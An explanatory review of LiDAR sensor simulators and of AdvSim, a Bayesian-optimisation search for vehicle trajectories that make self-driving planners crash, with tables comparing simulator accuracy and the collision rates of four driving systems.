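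In *URL-Sim*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed seven simulators on the same consumer graphics card, using scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. The three neural simulators produced 0.2 to 1.7 sweeps per second, and the four Gaussian simulators produced 9.7 to 20.1. A real sensor that spins ten times a second records 200 sweeps in a 20-second closed-loop test. Simulating them takes about 17 minutes at 0.2 sweeps per second. URL-Sim produces 17.6 per second and takes about 11 seconds, so it can keep up with the real sensor.

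The optimiser still has to build each scene first. In Kang and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA's existing system, NuRec, averaged 80 minutes per Waymo scene. Instant LiDAR, also from NVIDIA, took 66 seconds because a network trained on other scenes predicts the Gaussians directly from the sweeps.

Instant LiDAR is faster than NuRec but somewhat less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Chamfer distance, which is the mean distance from each simulated point to the nearest real point plus the mean distance from each real point to the nearest simulated point. It was 0.276 m for Instant LiDAR and 0.141 m for NuRec.

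These figures are hard to compare between papers, so a simulator's rank within one comparison is more informative than its score. On Waymo data, the Gaussian simulator LiDAR-GS has a Chamfer distance of 0.059 in *LiDAR-GS++* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 0.176 in Kang and colleagues' tests, and 1.30 in Qian and colleagues'. *LiDAR-GS++* and the original LiDAR-GS paper have the same lead author. Kang and colleagues had to repair the released LiDAR-GS code, which failed in all 13 of their attempts to run it. Qian and colleagues chose scenes with moving people and cyclists, and they describe LiDAR-GS as limited to static scenes. The papers may also calculate the distance differently.

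People are particularly hard to simulate because their shape changes as they walk. A simulator that treats a pedestrian as rigid blurs their legs. URL-Sim attaches its Gaussians to a jointed model of the human body and uses a network to learn how cyclists change shape. Adding these two methods, with everything else unchanged, cut the Chamfer distance from 0.071 to 0.047.

Qian and colleagues' other figures show that a low median error can hide large mistakes. URL-Sim's median depth error on Waymo was about 2 cm, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes much more weight, was about 6 m. An error of 60 m on just 1% of rays could produce that. Some of those rays probably pass near the edge of an object, where a tiny error can determine whether the ray hits a pedestrian or a building far behind them. A detector depends on those edges to find the pedestrian's outline.

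### A lane away from the recording

Most accuracy tests leave out some recorded sweeps and measure how well the simulator reproduces them. This is fairly easy because the sensor recorded other sweeps within a metre or two, just before and after the missing ones. But a car that swerves into the next lane sees surfaces from angles the recording never covered.

Chen and colleagues tested LiDAR4D, a neural simulator, and four Gaussian simulators, including their own LiDAR-GS++, on Para-Lane, a dataset with real LiDAR sweeps from neighbouring lanes of the same road. They built each scene from a drive in one lane, simulated sweeps 3.5 m to the side, and compared them with real ones.

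| Simulator | Time to build a scene | Sweeps per second | Chamfer distance on the recorded path | Chamfer distance 3.5 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR4D | 426 min | 1.7 | 0.112 | 1.518 |
| LiDAR-RT | 213 min | 20.7 | 0.159 | 0.482 |
| GS-LiDAR | 129 min | 10.8 | 0.086 | 0.305 |
| LiDAR-GS | 18 min | 15.8 | 0.090 | 0.270 |
| LiDAR-GS++ | 26 min | 16.2 | 0.079 | 0.102 |

LiDAR4D's error grew almost fourteenfold and the errors of the three older Gaussian simulators at least tripled, while LiDAR-GS++'s error rose by less than a third. These averages cover only three clips, but the differences are large.

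LiDAR-GS++ does better because it uses a diffusion model to fill in what the recording lacks. It simulates a rough sweep from the neighbouring lane, cleans it up with the diffusion model, and adds the result to the simulator's training data. Without the diffusion model, the error at 3.5 m was 0.264. Using all the generated data cut it to 0.163 but made the simulator slightly worse on the recorded path. Chen and colleagues therefore use the generated data only where the average and median distances along a ray disagree, a sign of uncertainty in the original model. This cut the error to 0.102.

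The filled-in surfaces are still guesses. A diffusion model can generate a plausible wall behind a parked truck even if the real scene had a gap between two buildings there, where someone could step out. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that large changes of viewpoint may also distort unobserved regions in URL-Sim.

Braking is easier to simulate than swerving because a car that brakes in its lane stays on the recorded path and only reaches each position later, so the recording still covers nearly all the background it sees. A car that swerves around an obstacle leaves that path during the most important part of the test, when the recording covers less of what it would see.

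### Does the driving system behave the same way?

A small geometric error may have no effect on the driving or cause a crash, depending on where it is. The better test is to run the same software on real and simulated versions of a scene and compare what it does.

Manivasagam and colleagues did this for a detector trained only on real data. They recreated real sweeps in LiDARsim, with each vehicle replaced by a similar one from their collection. At the 0.7 overlap, the detector's AP was 75.2% on the real sweeps and 77.9% on the simulated ones. They also measured agreement:

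agreement = (objects found in both + objects missed in both) / all objects

Agreement was 94.7% at an overlap of 0.5 and 86.5% at 0.7. At 0.7, then, the detector found 13.5% of the objects in only one of the two versions. The two AP figures still differ by less than three points because these mistakes largely cancelled out in the average. Agreement can also be high by chance. If a detector finds 90% of objects in each version and its misses are unrelated, agreement will be 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

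Kang and colleagues ran the CenterPoint detector on real and simulated Waymo sweeps. They also moved the simulated sensor 3 m to the left, where no real sweep exists. The table includes LiDAR-EVS, the older simulator that did best after the move.

| Point cloud | Vehicle AP, recorded path | Pedestrian AP, recorded path | Vehicle AP, 3 m left | Pedestrian AP, 3 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sweeps | 67.1% | 59.1% | – | – |
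| NuRec | 44.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| LiDAR-EVS | 41.9% | 27.0% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Instant LiDAR | 52.4% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 26.6% |

The figures for the recorded path come from only 24 sweeps that the simulators had not used to build the scenes. NuRec's Chamfer distance was about half of Instant LiDAR's, yet the detector did worse on NuRec's sweeps, so a low Chamfer distance doesn't guarantee that a detector will behave normally. Even with Instant LiDAR, the detector lost more than 40% of its precision on pedestrians. If a driving system hits a pedestrian in such a simulation, the simulated point cloud may well be the cause.

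Some of the loss after the sideways move could be genuine, because a real LiDAR 3 m to the left would also have a different view of the same objects. Separating the two causes would require a real sweep from that position.

LiDARsim's results look much closer to real data than those of the newer simulators, but the tests differ too much to rank the simulators. LiDARsim used several drives per street and filled the scenes with complete vehicle models, and the researchers tested it on their own company's data. The newer simulators had to rebuild every object from the data captured in one drive.

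A detector test still leaves out prediction and planning. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, set a stricter standard, that the whole driving system should perform in simulation exactly as it would in the same real-world scenario. They pair a recorded scene with a digital copy and compare perception, prediction and planning on the two versions. They can also add or remove one LiDAR effect at a time to see which ones change the driving. All five authors worked at Waabi, which relies on simulation to test its own vehicles.

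*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) describes another way to get matched pairs. The researchers recorded the GPS position of every vehicle during real drives and replayed those movements in a 3D simulator, with a sensor model set up to match the real LiDAR. Because the scenes and vehicles are the same, any remaining difference in a detector's results should come from the simulated data. This study, like Kang and colleagues', tests detectors rather than the full system. Yang and colleagues compared detection, forecasting and planning, but the improvement they report for UniSim is over earlier camera simulators.

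Even a good result on paired scenes covers only situations that somebody recorded, while an adversarial search looks for unusual scenes and keeps whichever gives the worst driving. Suppose a flaw in the simulated data causes a false failure in one edited scene in 100. A search that tries 100 independent variations would then have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one false failure, even if average agreement on ordinary traffic were high.

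### Glass, mirrors, double returns and rain

Manivasagam and colleagues note that laser pulses pass through window glass at most angles and produce no detectable return. Glass may also let visible light through and block infrared, or the reverse, so a camera and a LiDAR can record the same window differently. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each Gaussian one opacity for the camera and another for the LiDAR. The optimiser learns both from the recording, so the simulator doesn't need labels for glass surfaces.

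Mirror-like surfaces are harder to simulate. A polished truck or a wet road can deflect a pulse onto a second object, and the sensor then records a point beyond the shiny surface, where nothing exists. LiDARsim follows each ray only to the first disc it hits. Its network can delete the point at that disc but can't add the false point beyond it.

A single pulse can also produce two returns. The beam widens as it travels, so part of it may hit the edge of a car while the rest continues to the wall behind. A simulator that gives each ray one distance must either keep one return or, worse, average the two. Manivasagam and colleagues tested these secondary returns in 2023 and concluded that simulators should not ignore them.

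The sensor's spin causes a different error. A sweep starts and ends in the same direction, but a tenth of a second apart, and a car crossing that direction at 20 m/s moves 2 m in that time. The LiDAR may record the car twice or miss part of it. Patakin and colleagues found that a standard Gaussian method distorted objects where the start and end of the sweep meet, and they corrected this by projecting each Gaussian separately for the start and the end.

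Researchers have examined the strength of each return, called its intensity, less closely than its position. The LiDARsim paper left simulating intensity for future work, and *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* excluded intensity from its comparison because nobody had validated the simulated values. A detector that uses intensity to recognise a reflective number plate or a road marking could therefore behave differently in simulation even if every point is in the right place.

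Rain weakens distant returns and adds false ones from droplets close to the sensor. A simulator that reconstructs a scene from a recording reproduces that day's weather, so a scenario edited from a dry drive tests the car in dry conditions unless somebody adds a separate rain model. LiDARsim leaves weather for future work as well.

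## How does AdvSim find the vehicle movements that make a driving system fail?

Once a program can produce LiDAR data for any proposed movement, it has to decide which movements to try. A vehicle can drive through a few seconds of traffic in endlessly many ways, and every trial requires a run of the driving system. Wang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem on two levels. The driving system picks the plan τ₀* that has the lowest cost given its sensor data, and AdvSim looks for the vehicle trajectory that makes this plan as bad as possible:

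τ_adv* = arg max L_adv(τ₀*(x_adv), x_adv), where x_adv = f(x, τ_adv, τ_sdv)

Here τ_adv is the altered vehicle's trajectory, x is the recorded data, f is the LiDAR editing function, and τ_sdv is the recorded path that the sensor follows. L_adv is the adversarial loss, a score that rises as the plan gets worse, so a movement that confuses the detector but leaves the plan unchanged does not raise it.

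### One round of the search

AdvSim first chooses a vehicle to alter and builds a set of trajectories which that vehicle may follow. It then repeats these steps, 75 times in the main experiments:

1. The search method proposes a perturbation δ, a list of numbers that sets the vehicle's starting state and controls.
2. A motion model turns δ into a trajectory.
3. The program replaces this trajectory with the closest one in the permitted set.
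4. The LiDAR simulator edits the recorded sweeps to match.
5. The driving system processes the edited sweeps and plans the next five seconds.
6. The program calculates the loss of that plan and adds it to a history, which the search method uses for its next proposal.

At the end, AdvSim returns the trajectory with the highest loss in the history.

The program tries the vehicle closest to the tested car first. If fewer than 100 of that vehicle's sampled trajectories are permissible, it moves on to the next closest, because a smaller set would give the search too few options. Wang and colleagues also tried altering up to five vehicles at once, but their main results come from altering one.

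### How far the vehicle can move

The motion model is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. It calculates where the car goes from its speed and steering, and ignores the forces on the tyres. *AdvDO* (2022), an attack on software that forecasts trajectories, writes such a model as four updates for each time step Δt:

v ← v + a Δt
θ ← θ + v κ Δt
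x ← x + v cos θ Δt
y ← y + v sin θ Δt

In these updates, v is speed, a is acceleration, θ is heading and κ is curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. *AdvDO* sets the curvature directly at each step, while AdvSim sets the curvature's rate of change, κ̇, which adds a fifth update, κ ← κ + κ̇ Δt. Limiting κ̇ prevents the vehicle from jumping from driving straight to turning sharply, which reflects the time a driver needs to turn the steering wheel.

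A perturbation therefore contains four changes to the starting state (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), followed by an acceleration and a change of curvature for each time step. If the controls changed once a second for five seconds, the search would have 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 numbers to choose. The supplement to the AdvSim paper gives these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change in starting position, along each axis | ±5 m |
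| Change in starting speed | ±5 m/s |
| Change in starting heading | ±45° |
| Acceleration | ±2 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | ±3 m/s² |
| Curvature | ±0.2 per metre, a turning radius of 5 m |
| Rate of change of curvature | 0.05 per metre per unit of time |

Changing the controls alone can greatly shift where a vehicle ends up. A vehicle that accelerates at 2 m/s² for 5 s ends up ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 m ahead of where it would have been at constant speed. A vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after 25 m, instead of covering 50 m in the same 5 s.

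AdvSim can also change a vehicle's starting state, which matters just as much as changing how it drives from there. Starting 5 m/s faster adds 25 m over the same five seconds, and starting 5 m further forward brings the total to 55 m. A lane is about 3.5 m wide, so a sideways shift of 5 m can start the vehicle in a different lane.

The limits on the controls, by contrast, allow only mild movements. Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²κ), so a vehicle at 10 m/s can use a curvature of only 0.03 m⁻¹, a radius of 33 m, and must slow to 3.9 m/s for the tightest permitted turn. If the limit on changing curvature is per second, a car at 10 m/s needs about 2.8 s to move over one 3.5 m lane and straighten up, which is brisk but ordinary. The limits rule out an emergency stop, since hard braking on a dry road can exceed 6 m/s².

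These acceleration limits also largely overcome a common objection to the bicycle model, which is that it ignores tyre forces. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) points out that planners that ignore these forces can produce paths no real car could follow. The largest combined acceleration AdvSim permits is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 m/s², which ordinary car tyres can provide on dry asphalt, though not on ice.

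The supplement sets no limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so a vehicle could go from speeding up at 2 m/s² to braking at 2 m/s² from one time step to the next. If a step lasted 0.1 s, the jerk would be 40 m/s³. According to *Comfort by Construction* (2026), the newer driving simulators Nocturne, Waymax and GPUDrive all use a bicycle model with fixed ranges for the controls, but none limits the resulting acceleration or jerk.

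### The permitted trajectories

The limits in the table don't prevent collisions, so AdvSim samples 200,000 trajectories for the chosen vehicle and removes those that leave the road, hit another actor, or hit the tested car on the path its human driver took in the recording. The checks cover six seconds, including one second of LiDAR data and the five seconds that the system plans.

When the search proposes a trajectory that would clip a parked car, the program substitutes the nearest one that passed these checks, as measured by L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between the two trajectories). Every scenario that AdvSim returns therefore comes from the sampled set. If a vehicle has only 100 permitted trajectories, 75 trials could cover up to three quarters of them, but a vehicle on an open road might have many thousands, of which the search would try only a tiny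 share.

AdvSim's most useful guarantee is that every altered scene has at least one path without a collision, which it ensures by checking the scene against the human driver's path. The tested car would be safe if it drove exactly as the human did and the other actors also moved as recorded. This excludes the unavoidable crashes that make many adversarial scenarios useless.

The same check excludes some hazards that a tester would want. Suppose the human drove at a steady 10 m/s, and the search generates a trajectory in which a van cuts in 8 m ahead and slows to 7 m/s. On the recorded path, the car would reach the van in 2.7 s, so AdvSim discards the trajectory. Yet a driver who reacted in half a second and braked gently, at 2 m/s², would close the gap by less than 4 m. The set therefore lacks any situation in which the tested car has to brake earlier or harder than the human did.

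Each collision in AdvSim's results therefore happens on a path that differs from the human driver's. The driving system may have misjudged the altered vehicle and, for example, swerved away from one that was never going to hit it. Or it may have already planned a different path in the original traffic, in which case the search only had to put a vehicle in the way.

Because the test is open-loop, the altered vehicle can also stay in its lane during the one second of LiDAR data, then drift sideways into a space that looked free when the system made its plan. The loss doesn't distinguish this case from one where the danger was already visible.

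The altered vehicle can also behave in unlikely or unlawful ways despite the guarantee. The road check uses a map to confirm that the vehicle stays on the road, but none of the checks require it to drive in the right direction, give way or stop at a red light. One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows a bus reversing in traffic. *AdvDO* shows a case from STRIVE, another scenario generator, where a vehicle drives on the wrong side of the road to hit the tested car. AdvSim's checks would probably permit that too, since the oncoming lane is part of the road.

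Some methods include likelihood in the search. Adaptive stress testing, described in the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), looks for disturbances that cause a failure while keeping the trajectories probable under a model of normal behaviour. It would favour a crash caused by ordinary late braking over one caused by a reversing bus. Its results depend on the accuracy of the behaviour model, which is hardest to check for rare manoeuvres.

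Other methods keep the altered trajectory close to recorded driving. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) reviews several, including one that scales the change down until speed, acceleration and jerk fall within the spread of the original dataset. Another uses a neural network trained to tell real trajectories from altered ones. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the risk that a poorly constrained search drifts into unrealistic motion, which such restrictions would reduce. But the search can find fewer rare hazards when the vehicle has to move more like recorded traffic.

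### How the search scores a plan

The adversarial loss adds three terms:

L_adv = l_IL + Σ l_col(t) + Σ c_s(t)

The imitation term l_IL grows with the distance between the system's plan and the human driver's path. It uses a smooth L1 distance, which in its usual form is d²/2 for distances below 1 and d − ½ above that. A deviation of 8 m scores 7.5, about twice as much as one of 4 m. With a squared distance, it would score four times as much, and a few large deviations would dominate.

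The collision term l_col adds a penalty for each moment when the plan overlaps any other actor, not only the altered vehicle. The safety term c_s penalises lane violations, high acceleration and jerk. Wang and colleagues write the formula as a minimum over all plans, but their algorithm scores only the plan that the driving system chose.

The imitation term is based on distance from the human's path, so it also penalises safe plans that differ from that path. In an example from the supplement, smoothly changing lanes to pass the altered bus raises the tested car's loss.

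Wang and colleagues ran the search with different combinations of terms to find out what each one contributes. They used P3, one of the four driving systems they tested, which predicts occupancy instead of boxes.

| Terms in the loss | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s | Lateral acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scenes | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 m/s² | 1.79 m/s³ |
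| Imitation | 14.8% | 7.06 m | 3.22 m/s² | 2.31 m/s³ |
| Collision | 30.6% | 5.31 m | 3.01 m/s² | 1.86 m/s³ |
| Safety | 9.0% | 5.30 m | 3.52 m/s² | 2.08 m/s³ |
| Imitation and collision | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 m/s² | 2.18 m/s³ |
| Collision and safety | 30.6% | 5.61 m | 3.44 m/s² | 2.07 m/s³ |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 m | 3.33 m/s² | 2.17 m/s³ |

The search finds collisions almost entirely because of the collision term. Searching only for lane violations and harsh driving produced collisions in 9.0% of scenes, hardly more than in unaltered traffic, so uncomfortable plans and dangerous plans seem to come from different situations. Adding the imitation term to the collision term raised the collision rate by 1.4 percentage points, or about six of the 409 scenes, which is too few to show a real benefit.

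Wang and colleagues conclude that each term worsens its own measure: the imitation term increases distance from the human's path, the collision term increases collisions, and the safety term reduces comfort. The table mostly supports this, but jerk, a comfort measure, was higher with the imitation term alone than with the safety term alone. A plan that strays far from the human's path probably involves more abrupt braking or steering.

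The three-term loss did not produce the worst value on any of the four measures. Wang and colleagues care most about collisions, so they used only the imitation and collision terms in their other experiments, without the safety term. The main collision rates therefore come from this two-term loss rather than the full formula.

AdvSim also compares this two-term loss with two earlier objectives. A search that brought the altered vehicle as close as possible to the tested car caused collisions in 13.5% of scenes, and a search that maximised the loss used to train P3 caused them in 18.3%. Closeness is a poor guide because vehicles in dense traffic routinely pass within a metre or two of each other, and because the tested car may hit a road user other than the altered vehicle.

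### Choosing the next trajectory to try

AdvSim can work with any black-box search method, and Wang and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation in their main experiments. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the loss from the trials so far and uses it to choose which perturbation to test next, because evaluating the model takes much less compute than another run.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar perturbations tend to have similar losses, and for each untried perturbation δ it gives a predicted loss μ(δ) and an uncertainty σ(δ). The uncertainty is small near perturbations that the search has already tried and large elsewhere. Bayesian optimisation then picks the perturbation with the highest upper confidence bound:

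UCB(δ) = μ(δ) + β σ(δ)

With β = 3, the value Wang and colleagues chose, the search estimates how high the loss could plausibly be at each point and tries the point with the highest estimate. A larger β makes the search favour unexplored regions over points close to those that have already produced a high loss.

A case with a single earlier trial shows how this balance works. Scale the losses so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let ρ be the correlation between the loss at the tried perturbation and the loss at a new one. If the trial had a loss of y, with no random noise, the formulas are:

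μ = ρ y, σ = √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose y = 2, a very good result for the search. For a similar perturbation with ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 1.6 and the uncertainty is 0.6, so the bound is 1.6 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4. For an entirely different perturbation with ρ = 0, the prediction is 0 and the uncertainty is 1, so the bound is 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The search tries the similar perturbation because its bound is higher.

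If the first trial had a loss of only 1, the bound for the similar perturbation would fall to 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. The bound for the different perturbation would still be 3, so the search would try that one next. Repeating the first trial is never worthwhile, because its uncertainty is 0.

With several trials, the Gaussian process weighs all of them together:

μ(δ) = kᵀ K⁻¹ y, σ²(δ) = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here y is the list of past losses, K holds the correlations between every pair of past trials, and k holds the correlations between the new perturbation and each past trial. After 75 trials, K is a 75-by-75 matrix, which a computer can invert in well under a second, so choosing the next trial takes far less time than running it.

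AdvSim uses the first 20 of its 75 trials to give the Gaussian process initial data, then selects the other 55 using the upper confidence bound.

The assumption that similar perturbations have similar losses is only roughly true here. If a vehicle arrives a tenth of a second later, it may just miss the tested car, and the collision cost drops to zero. The loss can also jump because the program replaces each proposal with the nearest permitted trajectory. Two similar proposals may become the same trajectory, with identical losses, or two quite different ones.

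### Five search methods compared

Wang and colleagues ran five search methods against P3. The number of trials and the GPU time in the table are for each scene.

| Search method | How it picks the next perturbation | Collisions within 5 s | Trials | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Highest upper confidence bound | 28.5% | 75 | 0.06 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random changes to the best candidates so far | 23.3% | 1,600 | 1.33 |
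| NES | Estimates the slope of the loss from random samples | 19.1% | 400 | 0.33 |
| Random search | Changes one number at a time and reverses the change if the loss doesn't rise | 14.7% | 100 | 0.08 |
| Bandit-TD | Estimates the slope and reuses earlier estimates | 14.6% | 100 | 0.08 |

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 32 candidates and runs for 50 generations, which makes 1,600 trials. In each generation, it is more likely to build new candidates from those with a higher loss, and it keeps the best candidate unchanged. At first, each number in a new candidate has a 50% chance of changing at random. Whenever progress stalls, the algorithm multiplies that chance by 0.9, down to a minimum of 10%, so the search narrows over time.

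NES (natural evolution strategies) and Bandit-TD try to estimate the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which a black-box test doesn't provide directly. They try small random changes, compare the losses, and step in the direction that looks best. Wang and colleagues suggest that this works poorly because the loss isn't smooth. For example, if ten small changes all leave the tested car clear of a collision, the collision term is zero for all ten and can't show which direction is better.

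Bayesian optimisation found the most collisions with the fewest trials. The genetic algorithm needed 21 times as many trials, and would take 544 hours to run on 409 scenes with one GPU, compared with about 25 hours for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation's five-point lead over the genetic algorithm in collision rate is less certain, because it amounts to about 21 scenes and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

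The comparison lacks a simple baseline. Random search makes small changes to one number at a time, so it stays near its starting point. A fairer test of Bayesian optimisation would draw 75 trajectories at random from the permitted set, run the driving system on each, and keep the worst. If this caused collisions in 25% of scenes, the Gaussian process would add little, whereas a rate of 12% would mean that Bayesian optimisation's results were mostly due to its search method. The published figures don't show which is true.

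The collision rates reported for P3 under Bayesian optimisation are also inconsistent. The comparison of search methods gives 28.5%, while the main results and the test of loss terms both give 32.0% for what appears to be the same experiment. The other three measures match exactly, at 6.63 m from the human path, 3.18 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 2.18 m/s³ of jerk. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference in either the conference paper or the later version with its supplement.

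One of the figures is most likely a misprint or left over from an earlier run, because two different sets of trajectories would rarely match to two decimal places on all three other measures. The 3.5-point gap is about 14 of the 409 scenes. Bayesian optimisation ranks first with either figure, but P3's collision rate is uncertain by a few points.

Another figure in the same comparison looks doubtful. With random search, P3's plans ended 4.35 m from the human path on average, closer than the 4.74 m in unaltered traffic, even though the search's loss rewards distance from that path.

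### When another search method fits better

Bayesian optimisation suits AdvSim because each trial is slow and the search has few numbers to choose. A grid with ten values for each of 14 numbers would need 100 trillion trials, but with only one number, the choice of method hardly matters. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to set one time value, between 6 and 18 s, that controls when a simulated pedestrian and a car meet. The search looked for the shortest time between one leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. It took 60 trials for each type of pedestrian, while a grid with a step of 0.2 s would have needed 61. The researchers acknowledge that a grid would have worked and say they chose a method that could also handle larger problems.

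That experiment also shows that running many trials can make a test less realistic. The researchers needed hundreds of automatic runs, so they tested the simple controller that comes with CARLA instead of Autoware, a full open-source driving system. AdvSim can test a full driving system because each trial involves a single plan.

Bayesian optimisation has more trouble with long lists of numbers, because a few dozen trials leave nearly all of the space unexplored. *AutoODD* (2025) describes variants that restrict the search to a small part of the space, and another that penalises perturbations similar to earlier ones so that the search returns a variety of failures. With AdvSim, if a vehicle could cause a crash either by braking or by merging, the tester would learn about only one.

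Genetic algorithms are still common because they easily handle discrete choices, such as which lane a vehicle starts in. *Dynasto* (2026) first trains an adversary to cause failures, then uses a genetic algorithm to vary the starting lane, speed and heading of both vehicles while replaying the recorded failures. Its simulator, HighwayEnv, has no LiDAR data to process, which makes the extra trials more practical.

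A tester with access to the internals of the simulator and the driving system may be able to use gradients instead of guessing. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches using gradients from a model of vehicle motion.

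## How did four driving systems perform in AdvSim's scenarios?

Wang and colleagues ran this search against four driving systems and measured how often each system's plan led to a collision within five seconds. The collision rate across systems ranged from 8.5% to 20.4% in the original scenes and from 25.2% to 42.2% in the altered ones.

### The 409 scenes

The recordings come from UrbanScenarios, a dataset of 5,000 drives of 25 s each in several North American cities. Much ordinary driving is unsuitable for this search because other vehicles are too few or too far away, so Wang and colleagues looked for the six seconds of each drive that left the car the least room for error. Every two seconds, they sampled 100 possible paths for each manoeuvre, such as keeping the lane or changing it, and calculated how many would hit another actor. They ignored collisions with stationary vehicles and with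 the vehicle directly ahead. They used the six seconds with the most collisions as the scene.

The data consisted of 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. The results below come from the validation scenes, so one percentage point is about four scenes. Each system received one second of LiDAR data and planned the next five seconds. AdvSim altered one vehicle per scene, and every other actor moved as it had in the recording.

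### Four routes from LiDAR to a plan

All four systems take LiDAR data and a detailed map as input. Uber's self-driving unit designed three of them, and the fourth uses direct imitation, an older approach.

The fourth system, IL (imitation learning), uses a network to predict the car's future positions directly from the LiDAR and map features. Training reduces the distance between those positions and the human driver's but adds no separate penalty for collisions, so a plan that clips a parked car by 20 cm can be scored as nearly perfect.

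Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe the system known as NMP. Its network gives every position around the car a cost at each future moment. The planner samples many drivable paths, adds up the costs along each one, and picks the cheapest:

τ* = arg min Σ c_t(τ_t)

Here τ_t is the car's position at time t and c_t is the network's cost for being there. The network is trained to assign the human driver's path a lower cost than the sampled alternatives, especially those that break traffic rules or hit something. A separate branch of the same network detects vehicles and forecasts their movement, but the planner doesn't use that branch's output.

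PLT's planner uses the system's detections and forecasts. Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built it from 30 interpretable costs, including overlap with another actor's forecast path, distance to the vehicle ahead and harsh braking. The system learns only the weight of each cost. If it forecasts that a pedestrian will enter the lane, it places a stopping point on the road and penalises any path that passes it, but it places no stopping point for a pedestrian it fails to detect.

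P3 replaces boxes with occupancy. Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, divide the road into 40 cm cells and estimate the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be in each cell, at half-second steps up to five seconds ahead. Separate layers cover actors that the LiDAR can't see because something hides them. For each type of actor and each moment, the safety cost of a path is:

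cost = w₁ o(0) + w₂ o(λ) v

In this formula, o(0) is the highest occupancy probability under the car's outline, o(λ) is the same with a safety margin λ around the car, v is the car's speed, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. P3 uses low probabilities that a detector with a 50% threshold would discard. If the network gives a cell a 20% chance of containing a pedestrian, halving the car's speed past that cell halves the second term, so this term favors slowing down even when the probability is low.

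### Collisions before and after

Each cell in the table gives the value in the original scenes, then in the altered ones.

| System | Collisions within 3 s | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 5.7% → 8.9% | 20.4% → 25.2% | 8.74 m → 10.77 m | not reported |
| NMP | 2.6% → 14.2% | 14.5% → 42.2% | 9.31 m → 13.24 m | 6.08 → 7.28 m/s³ |
| PLT | 1.3% → 5.5% | 12.1% → 31.6% | 5.10 m → 7.32 m | 1.91 → 2.38 m/s³ |
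| P3 | 0.8% → 3.9% | 8.5% → 32.0% | 4.74 m → 6.63 m | 1.79 → 2.18 m/s³ |

Wang and colleagues report an average collision rate of 32.8% in the altered scenes, "over 200% more" than in the originals. The 32.8% is correct, but the increase is 136%, because the original rates average 13.9%. The altered scenes therefore caused about 2.4 times as many collisions. The error may have come from treating "236% of the original rate" as an increase of that size. Only P3's rate rose by more than 200%, because it started so low.

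AdvSim still failed to make P3 crash in about two thirds of the scenes. In Wang and colleagues' examples, P3 changed lanes smoothly to get round the altered vehicle, pulled over, or stayed where it was because people were on the crossing.

The strangest result is that IL's collisions rose by only about 20 scenes. IL already had the most collisions in unaltered traffic, so the small rise doesn't make it robust. The search also seems to have worked poorly on IL, which crashed in 26.4% of the scenes AdvSim had designed to defeat P3 and 25.2% of those designed for IL itself. The 25.2% is therefore better read as a minimum, as are the other systems' collision rates in the altered scenes.

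### Which stage failed?

Three of the systems report what they detected and forecast, so Wang and colleagues could measure those stages too.

| System | Rise in collisions within 5 s | Vehicle detection | Vehicle forecasts at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMP | 27.7 points | AP 81.7% → 72.7% | error 2.80 m → 3.21 m |
| PLT | 19.5 points | AP 83.5% → 75.2% | error 3.32 m → 3.75 m |
| P3 | 23.5 points | F1 64.9% → 63.2% | F1 48.6% → 45.9% |

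(Five of the differences printed in the AdvSim paper don't match the values beside them. PLT's loss of precision, for example, appears as 7.7 points instead of 8.3.)

Detection and forecasting got worse, but these averages can't show why any particular car crashed. They cover every vehicle within 72 m ahead or behind and 40 m to either side, and most of those vehicles don't affect the plan. NMP's forecast error grew by 41 cm on average. Spread evenly across all vehicles, that increase might not matter at all, but if it all came from one vehicle in ten, that vehicle's forecast would be about 4 m further off, which is more than the width of a lane.

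The averages also leave out pedestrians, so a system could miss a person and run them over without changing those figures. This could partly explain why P3's collision rate rose by 23.5 points while its detection score fell by less than two. Its planner may also have reacted badly to vehicles that the system detected correctly.

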